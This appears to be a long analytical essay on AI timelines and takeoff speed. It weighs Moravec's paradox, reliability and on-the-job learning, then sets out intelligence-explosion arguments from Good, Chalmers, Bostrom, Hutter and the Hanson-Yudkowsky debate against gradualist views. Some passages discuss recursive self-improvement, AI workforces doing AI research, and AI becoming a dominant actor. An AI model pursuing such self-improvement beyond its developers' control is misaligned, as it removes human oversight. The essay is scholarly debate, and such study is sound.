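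AI's abstract reasoning has meanwhile advanced quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote even before these results that, though he still unloads the dishwasher, he never expected anyone to need him to prove another theorem.

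Moravec's paradox has therefore held up very well, but it is no longer a reason to expect a long wait for a machine that can do nearly all *intellectual* work. In 2017 it was reasonable to think that abstract reasoning would stall without a child's grasp of objects and space, but machines developed the reasoning first. The paradox is now a strong argument for a long wait only under a stricter standard that includes nursing, plumbing and housework.

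Driverless taxis are a harder case to judge. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within a given area before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, was running services in five major cities by 2025 and planned to double that number in 2026. Brooks doesn't think this proves him wrong, because remote staff give the cars guidance in situations the software can't resolve, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. Reliance on remote staff caused problems when the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety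 incidents. Even so, they were giving more than half a million rides a week by November, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

The driverless taxi service that Brooks ruled out until 2032 arguably exists already, if "driverless" means what most people would take it to mean, that only passengers are in the car. It doesn't yet meet Brooks's own definition, which excludes remote human help. He also predicted that no such service would reach fifty of the hundred largest US cities before 2028. He now counts cars with remote helpers when judging that prediction, and still expects to be right.

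### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who helped found modern neural-network research and was chief AI scientist at Meta until November 2025, thinks language models are the wrong kind of machine. They learn to predict the next piece of a text, whereas he wants to build *world models*, which predict how a given action will change the world. According to Brown University (2026), he explained that a system with a good world model can plan because it can compare the results of different actions before taking any. People do this without noticing when they carry a full cup of tea and slow down because they foresee that hurrying will spill it.

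His favourite comparison is with a small child. All the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has already taken in about as much through her eyes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. For a child who is awake eleven hours a day, that is about 1.7 megabytes a second. But the comparison doesn't measure how much anyone learns from those bytes. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and children born blind still grow up with common sense.

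LeCun has not softened his view as the models have improved. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said on a 2025 podcast quoted by Fortune (2025). At Brown in April 2026 he called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS". Interviewed by Gamble that summer in *AI for the Real World*, he acknowledged that today's models were useful but said they would "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. Both have a stake in the matter, since Gamble's firm invests in LeCun's company, AMI Labs. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes the company as tackling Moravec's paradox. According to FutureSearch, AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion and may have no product for about five years. FutureSearch estimates a 15% chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

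Brooks makes a related complaint about language models, which he says produce something that *sounds like* an answer. The first time he used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for a programming job, but the library calls didn't exist, though their names looked exactly right. That was a fair description of early chatbots, but it can't account for the mathematics. OpenAI also published its local smoothing proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before, so a text that only sounded like a proof would fail.

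LeCun's narrower claim, that scaling language models will not be enough by itself, may well be true, but it matters less than it did because the companies do not rely on size alone. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four sources of progress: initial training on huge amounts of data; reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success; extra computing time for each answer; and software that lets models act as agents.

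LeCun's argument is about how to reach human-level AI rather than how long it will take. If AMI Labs succeeds quickly, human-level machines could arrive soon even if he is right about language models. Brooks is doubtful about much of the work on world models. He finds it absurd that some researchers spend millions training systems to learn a model of the world from video games when the games' programmers have already written one into the code.

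### Seventy years of false alarms

Hanson was a 25-year-old physics student in 1983 when he read about dramatic new demonstrations of AI. He concluded that machines must be close to out-thinking people, left his course and spent nine years in AI research. He now says that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that we misjudge them because our own minds feel much simpler than they are.

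Brooks has made a similar argument, citing Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI. Experts did no better than anyone else, and many of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The economist John Quiggin (2026) joked about this pattern in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

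In a comment on Brooks's essay, Sotala himself pointed out that so much uncertainty doesn't justify confidence in a late date either. Not all forecasters have kept postponing their dates. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would be able to pass for human in conversation around 2029, which was then 24 years away. He gave the same year to IEEE Spectrum in 2017, and it is now three years away, though he may turn out to be wrong.

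Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, so it is no longer true that forecasters always expect too much. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also expected too little, though by a smaller margin, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, judged her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" only a month after making them. However, eighteen months is short compared with seventy years, and predicting test scores is not the same as predicting human-level AI.

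Hanson makes a more careful version of the case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He argues that most innovation consists of many small steps. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. If AI improves that way too, and has taken seventy years to get halfway to human level, it is very unlikely to get the rest of the way in five. If human-level AI could instead appear in one leap, and the average wait were 200 years, the chance would be about 1 in 200 every year, including next year.

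Hanson's argument works only if progress continues at a roughly constant pace, and small steps can come quickly. It also needs an estimate of how far along we are. For this Hanson relied on experienced researchers, nearly all of whom felt that the goal was distant. Such feelings can change fast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade, then wrote two months later that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Hanson also expected intelligence to come from a great many specialised tools, which fits poorly with a single general model that translates, programs and proves theorems.

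Hanson prefers to judge AI by what it earns rather than by demonstrations. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers far more than AI, whose share he found tiny and rising very slowly. A guest on Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* remarks that extending this trend gives a wait of centuries. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI earned 0.1% of the total, its share would reach 100% in about a century if it doubled every ten years, but in about ten years if it doubled every year. Income is a sensible measure of what AI contributes now, since customers usually pay for things they have found useful, but it would give very late warning of what is coming.

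### Reliability and learning on the job

Employers need work that is right nearly every time, and AI systems are much less dependable than their best results suggest. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, managed tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 26 minutes at 80%. Small error rates add up over a long job, so a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

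By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but a gap remains between the tasks they can sometimes complete and those they can complete reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published earlier in the year, forecast that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at some software projects requiring years of human work, but 90% of the time only at tasks requiring hours or days. The years-long projects also had to be easy to check and require few new ideas.

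That condition helps to explain why mathematics and programming moved first. A model can attempt a proof or a program thousands of times and find out at once whether it works, but a robot can't learn to lift frail patients by trial and error because its failures would injure them. Much office work is also hard to check, since a lawyer, for example, may not learn for years whether a contract she drafted was a good one.

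The unreliability of current AI is a reason to doubt that it has reached human level, but gives little reason to expect a wait of centuries. METR found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with 80% success was doubling about as fast as the length they can complete with 50% success. GPT-5's two figures are about 2.4 doublings apart, so if the length doubles every six months, the 80% measure is little more than a year behind. A 99.9% measure would be further behind, and nobody has shown that the same trend holds at that level.

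Learning on the job may be the more serious obstacle. After six months, a new employee knows which supplier is always late and why the last reorganisation failed. A language model's training normally ends before it is put to use, and its only information about a particular office is the text it is given. In 2018 Brooks expected conversational systems with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, but he now calls that too optimistic. He thinks they will need some kind of memory for events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself. Researchers are working on both, but in January he judged that more work was needed.

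Unlike the objection about dexterity, this one applies to purely intellectual work, and none of the results in mathematics answers it. But it doesn't support Brooks's estimate of "well over 100 years" either. By his own rule, a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to mature. Counting from 2023, when language models took off, a solution would arrive between 2033 and 2043, unless it needs several new ideas that must be developed in sequence.

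## The case for an intelligence explosion

Even if machines that learn on the job don't arrive until the 2040s, AI might then improve very fast. Most of the argument for this predates language models and is based on few measurements, so it relies heavily on reasoning about what a good designer can do.

### Good's inference

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

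Chalmers spells out the missing step in the argument by explaining why the first ultraintelligent machine could design something better than itself. If people designed it, it is among the machines people can design. A machine that can beat the best human design can therefore produce something better than itself. The next machine is an even better designer, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each one after it.

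This argument doesn't show how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Another weakness is that Good compares the machine with a single person. Hundreds of people design a modern AI system, using tools and published results from thousands more, so a machine cleverer than each of them could still contribute less than all of them together.

Good also thought that designers would need to understand human thought much better, and he devoted part of his paper to a theory of how the brain represents meaning. Engineers built today's language models without such a theory, by training very large networks. A machine that helped with this work would probably start by improving the training, since nobody designs the finished mind in advance.

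In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) gave a reason to expect an intelligence explosion to be fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can test possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace humans as humans outpace animals. The argument is an analogy with a single event, the rise of human intelligence, and provides no estimate of how fast machines would improve.

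Vinge quotes Good's remark about the "last invention" with a condition many people leave out, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also quotes Good's forecast that someone would probably build it in the twentieth century. Good was wrong about the date, but his inference doesn't depend on it. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast still has four years to run.

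### The premise that matters most

Chalmers set the argument out in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

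Every step assumes that no war, decision not to build the machines, or other obstacle prevents it. Chalmers defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Engineers can extend software that learns, for example by improving its learning algorithm. A faithful copy of a brain is harder to extend, because copying it more accurately only gives a better copy of the same mind.

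The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first system. Reaching that point takes less than a year if each generation takes a week, and about half a century if each takes a year. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even though each machine is more intelligent than the last.

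Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability can make a large difference to what people design, and his example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, compared with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than him but much less able to design a computer, so the example doesn't link design ability to intelligence.

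Thorstad is right that the example cannot support such a general claim, but the argument can work with a weaker one. Chalmers points out that proportionality need only hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. It need not involve general intelligence either. If better programmers can build still better programmers, programming ability could explode by itself, and other abilities would follow to the extent that they correlate with it. He finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness. AI's recent progress has been uneven in roughly this way, with programming and mathematics far ahead of dexterity.

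Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people might choose not to build such machines, or that the machines might choose not to build their successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government wouldn't try to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a foreign power might then create one first.

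### Faster minds and better minds

In a *speed explosion*, by contrast, the same mind runs faster and faster. Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1985 that human-level machines designing computer chips would run faster on each new chip and so finish the next one sooner. Either kind of explosion could happen without the other, but together they would reinforce each other, because a mind that is both faster and better at design would need less time for each generation and gain more from it.

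Vinge illustrates why speed alone might be disappointing by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. But a human-level mind would gain a great deal from speed. A mathematician who thought a thousand times faster would do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

She would gain much less in a subject that depends on experiments, because cells would still divide at their usual rate. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly objects on these grounds that progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) writes that, from its own point of view, a fast mind has longer to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of thinking, so its decisions are better reasoned but less well informed.

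Hutter largely agrees with Chalmers that an explosion could happen, but he doubts anyone would notice it. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, life feels the same to them, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If the extra power is used to add inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. People outside could at first record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further behind. Eventually the activity might look to them like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does.

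The objection works best for a sealed-off society. AI companies sell what their systems produce, so outsiders would see new drugs and machines even if they couldn't follow the thinking behind them. The fast researchers would notice too, because every experiment in the outside world would seem to take longer. Hutter also considers machines that keep turning more matter into computers, which people competing with them for resources would easily notice.

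Two of Hutter's other doubts are more troublesome for the argument. He thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improve, although he says little about why. Many people now expect a *software-driven* explosion of this kind, which needs no extra chips. Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot improve, however fast it runs. The real world is far more complex, and he doubts that humans are close to any limit, but he cannot rule it out.

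### Effort divided by resistance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reduced the question of takeoff speed to a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ resistance to improvement

Nick Bostrom calls the effort put into making a system more intelligent "optimization power" and the system's resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. If a team puts in 20 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 4 units, the system gains 5 points a year. If AI doubles the effort, the gain rises to 10 points, but if each point also comes to require twice the effort, the gain is 5 again. These quantities have no agreed units, so the formula is more useful for organising the argument than for calculating a date.

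The formula has dramatic consequences once a system does most of the work of improving itself, because effort then grows with intelligence. The results below assume that effort is proportional to intelligence and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Each time intelligence doubles, resistance... | Time for the second doubling | Time to reach about a thousand times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
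| doubles | 2 years | about 1,000 years |
| stays the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| halves | 6 months | just under 2 years |

Resistance therefore matters at least as much as the machine's help with its own design.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought intelligence would be hard to raise by some means, such as better diets or better-run organisations, but might be easy to raise in AI. A project might be missing only one crucial insight. Once it had that, the system could read everything people have written, and its owners could buy it more hardware. Effort would also rise as successes attracted investors. He concluded that a takeoff would probably last minutes to years, though he didn't rule out a slower one.

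The guide disputes this argument, and comments beneath the guide explain much of the problem. Reading the internet and buying more hardware could produce a sudden jump only if developers had neglected them until then, but developers tend to use whatever helps as soon as they can. Language models, for example, learned from much of the internet on the way to becoming useful, so the first human-level machine will already have used this source of improvement.

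Bostrom also gave a model of the third kind in the table, in which improvements become easier. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. To justify the model, Bostrom supposed that a system had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. He said this rate roughly matched the combined effect of better software and Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips.

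Thorstad shows that the history of chips supports neither half of this assumption. The number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. The effort was not constant either. Each doubling took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, which means that resistance was rising. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's model, but it does not show how resistance behaves for AI software, which researchers have since tried to measure directly.

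### One system or many firms

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now MIRI, argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008. They agreed that self-improving machines could matter enormously but disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else by improving itself, which Yudkowsky called going "foom".

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that makes tools to help improve other tools, keeps nearly all of them to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

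The nearest real example of a self-improving team that Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this seemingly ideal start, the team's tools didn't make it radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

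Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped too little in improving the tools themselves. He put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A programmer with a mouse still thinks with the same brain, but an AI system that discovers a better way of thinking could build it into itself and use it to look for the next one. Yudkowsky thought this kind of feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood "recursivity", and he saw no reason why AI systems would build on their past successes more than human teams do.

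Events since then have given both men some support. Yudkowsky can point to the transformer, a single design useful for many kinds of work. But Google published the design and its competitors adopted it, and Hanson had said that ideas leaking between firms would help keep the leader from getting far ahead. No small team working in a basement has taken over. Neither view has been fully tested, however, because people are still deeply involved in designing each new system.

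By 2017, Yudkowsky was putting less weight on self-improvement. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he called it only one consideration in judging how quickly AI might gain abilities. He noted that programs that play the board game Go had just improved very rapidly without anything he would count as self-improving AI.

### Brains that depend on a civilisation

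Yudkowsky was responding to the AI researcher François Chollet, whose essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argues that the idea misunderstands intelligence. Crivello quotes Chollet's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. In Chollet's view, a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and other people. Most human intelligence is stored in our civilisation, and our surroundings now limit us more than our brains do. A physicist born 20,000 years ago would have had much the same brain as one today but no mathematics to learn and no telescope, so he thinks a better brain in a box would achieve far less than its designers hoped.

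Chollet mocked the idea of intelligence as a kind of superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's reply that this is a good description of how a human would look to a chimpanzee. He added that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517. The chimpanzee comparison is a good answer, because better brains clearly helped make civilisation possible. But the comparison with 1517 seems to me to support Chollet, since people then had the same brains as we do, and the difference is what their descendants learned and built.

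Language models have also weakened part of the objection since 2017. Much of what civilisation knows is written down, and the models learn from it in training, so a new system starts with a large share of that knowledge. Copies of a system could pass discoveries to one another much faster than people can teach their children. Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to answer, because even a machine that has read every physics paper has to wait for the next experiment.

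### How much growth the argument needs

Thorstad's main objection is that advocates of an intelligence explosion haven't met the burden of proof. Growth that keeps accelerating until machines surpass us as far as we surpass mice would be extraordinary, so they need very strong evidence, and he thinks they offer only suggestive considerations. He compares their reasoning to a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population in 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then its growth slowed.

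He expects progress in AI to slow down too, because researchers find the easy ideas first and good ones become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Cleverer researchers would discover more, but the remaining discoveries would still be the difficult ones. A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast.

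Another of his arguments is weaker than it looks because it relies on a logarithmic scale. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, since exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But every 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear gains in points are exponential gains in odds. The scale doesn't explain everything, since he cites similar results for weather prediction, but it shows that growth can easily look explosive or steady depending on the measure.

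Some defenders reply that nobody has found a limit that would rule out a fast takeoff. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that AI systems could plausibly become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks, partly because no meaningful minimum time is known. The lack of a known limit is a reason not to dismiss a fast takeoff, but it doesn't make one likely. Thorstad explicitly asks for more than a lack of evidence against the possibility.

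A better reply is that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to go as far as he supposes. He allows that ideas becoming harder to find may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If AI made ten years' progress in one year and then slowed down, the result would fall far short of his example of the mice, but governments would still have only a tenth of the time to react. His objections are therefore much stronger against Bostrom's march towards infinity than against a short burst of progress.

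### A workforce instead of a single program

Older versions of the argument often featured one program rewriting its own code. Most recent versions, including the scenario *AI 2027*, involve a large workforce of AIs doing AI research inside a company. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff had already discussed a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers.

The process starts when an AI system can do the job of a competent AI researcher. The company that built it then runs many copies on chips it already owns. The copies propose new algorithms, write the code, run experiments and study the results. Their discoveries go into the next system, which does better research or costs less to run, so the company can afford more copies. Working around the clock at human speed, 100,000 copies would put in as many hours as 420,000 people working forty hours a week.

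In this version, a system no better than a good human researcher would be enough to start the process, provided it took few resources to copy. It would not need to surpass everyone at everything, as Good's machine does. This version also combines the two sides of the 2008 debate. Hanson's thousands of small insights could come from a community of artificial researchers, while the fast feedback Yudkowsky described would take place inside a single company.

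More researchers do not automatically make better decisions, though. Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is. Copies of one system may also share the same blind spots, so the hundred-thousandth could add much less than the first. Running the extra copies would also take chips away from their experiments, unless the company bought more chips.

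## The view that change will be large but gradual

Some people expect AI to change nearly everything over years or decades, without a sudden break. They give a lot of weight to the work that remains after something is invented. A hundred thousand artificial researchers could design a new drug in a data centre, but somebody would still have to test it on patients and persuade doctors to prescribe it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will need decades to put AI to full use, however fast the technology improves. Christiano's claim is about the technology itself and is logically independent of theirs. He expected AI to improve smoothly enough that weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived.

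### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects on the economy will take decades. This is what they mean by "normal" in the title, which has misled many readers. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they compare AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. They offer their view as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

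They separate four stages, each with its own obstacles. The table follows Narayanan's World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, and adds electricity for comparison.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invention** | The principles of electromagnetism | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| **Products** | Motors and lamps | A code editor with a model built in | Impressive systems are often unreliable |
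| **Early adoption** | A factory owner buys a motor | People make simple apps for themselves | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| **Adaptation** | Owners rebuild factories around motors | Firms and professions reorganise around AI | Organisations, laws and habits change slowly |

At the product stage, the problem is often consistency. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might do seven tasks perfectly every time and always fail at three others. A company could then safely use it for the seven. Or it might fail unpredictably at any of the ten tasks, three times in ten. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, complains that the usual tests don't distinguish the two cases. His team found that models' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

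Even a reliable tool may speed up a whole job less than it speeds up one task within it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest includes finding out what customers need, planning, and taking responsibility for what the company releases. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish projects 1.5 times as fast. But agents can already draft plans and run tests, so the other two-thirds may not stay as slow as Narayanan expects.

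The stages can also slow one another. Engineers had to train self-driving cars partly on real roads, so they couldn't perfect the product before anyone used it.

### Forty years to electrify the factory

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines around the shaft, and much of the apparatus kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

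At first, many owners used electric motors to turn the old shafts, or shorter ones that each drove a group of machines. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes how this could make a factory look less productive for a while, because the owner had added expensive equipment to a building designed for steam. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the change to 1880–1930 and concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

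Factories took roughly forty years to get halfway to full electrification, and national productivity growth sped up only after that. Much of the benefit depended on new buildings and a different way of organising work, so better motors alone could not have removed the delay.

Some of the other causes apply less to AI. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified gained a great deal, but many did not electrify, and the study points to shortages of finance and infrastructure. A firm that wants to try a chatbot needs a cheap subscription and an internet connection, which it usually already has, so it can start using AI much sooner than a mill could start using electricity. The comparison with electricity does seem fair to me when it comes to reorganising the firm. The forty-year figure is therefore useful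 as a warning, but not as a forecast.

### What a data centre cannot hurry

Narayanan's main example of an outside limit is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. If designing a drug takes 5 years and testing it takes 10, an AI system that designs it instantly cuts the total from 15 years to 10.

However, a delay alone would not make the change gradual, because it does not limit the number of new treatments. If AI produced a hundred times as many good drugs, and there were enough patients and doctors to test them all, patients would wait ten years and then get a hundred times as many new treatments.

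Trials can also go faster. Regulators first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, because companies overlapped the phases of testing, governments paid in advance, and infections were common enough to give quick results. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis, followed by questions such as what prevents computer simulations from replacing some drug tests.

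Manufacturing has delays of its own. A chip factory takes several years to build, and a new mine often takes more than ten. AI could produce an excellent design for a household robot in an afternoon, but the manufacturer would still need motors, and the motor supplier might be waiting for magnets.

Institutions can be slower still. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. AI also makes it easier to file a lawsuit, which creates more work for opposing lawyers. Everyone involved may be more productive without the courts settling disputes any sooner.

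Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a superintelligence would be far better than people at most tasks. No machine can predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow too large. They expect elections to be similarly hard to predict, and think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of human forecasters. Rees thinks brains may be close to their biological limits, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that our learning and tools are usually what limit us, and AI can improve both.

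This argument is weaker now than when they made it. Mathematicians with ample learning and tools spent decades on the local smoothing conjecture, but OpenAI's models proved it. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great discoveries, a claim that is hard to maintain after that autumn's proofs. He could reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and that those proofs do not make elections more predictable.

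### What employers had done by late 2026

Surveys differ widely on how many businesses use AI. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) reports Stanford's estimate that 88% of organisations used it in 2025. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of American businesses did, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. Much of the gap probably arises because most American businesses are small, and a large company can count as a user if one department has tried AI.

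In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

Narayanan's World Bank talk shows why wide use can have a small effect on productivity. He cites earlier figures in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, productivity across the economy rises by only 0.125% to 0.875%. The models have improved greatly since then, so the effect is probably larger now. By the same arithmetic, if AI made a fifth of all working hours 25% more productive, the gain would be 5%.

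Evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

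Narayanan is reassured by what has happened to radiologists and translators. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and said people should stop training for the job. But the number of radiologists has grown, partly because demand for scans rises as they become faster and cheaper. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

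All this is consistent with both a slow transformation and the early years of a fast one, because employers who plan to reorganise in 2028 now look much like those who never will.

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these were curious people trying a much-discussed app, and that it apparently had only 200 million users a year later. They also say that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which spend longer on an answer, fewer than 1% of users tried them on a given day. Use then rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

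That example seems to support both sides. For a year, hundreds of millions of people ignored a better tool they already had access to, which is good evidence for slow adoption. Then a software change got many of them to use it almost immediately. Companies can remove some obstacles to adoption by making AI easier to use, but they can't change employment contracts that way.

### Weaker versions come first

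Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a superhuman AI would still be extraordinarily useful. By the time the superhuman AI arrived, the earlier version would have transformed the economy and given its owners much of the military advantage, so the world would already be changing very fast. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano admitted that he didn't really understand why so many people in AI safety expected a sudden jump instead.

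Change might be sudden where something works only when it is nearly complete. Uranium just short of the critical mass can't sustain a chain reaction, but a little more can. AI research might behave like this if a system that did 95% of the work still had to wait for people to do the rest. Christiano's argument is strongest where partial success is useful, as it usually is in commercial software, and weaker where one missing ability delays everything else.

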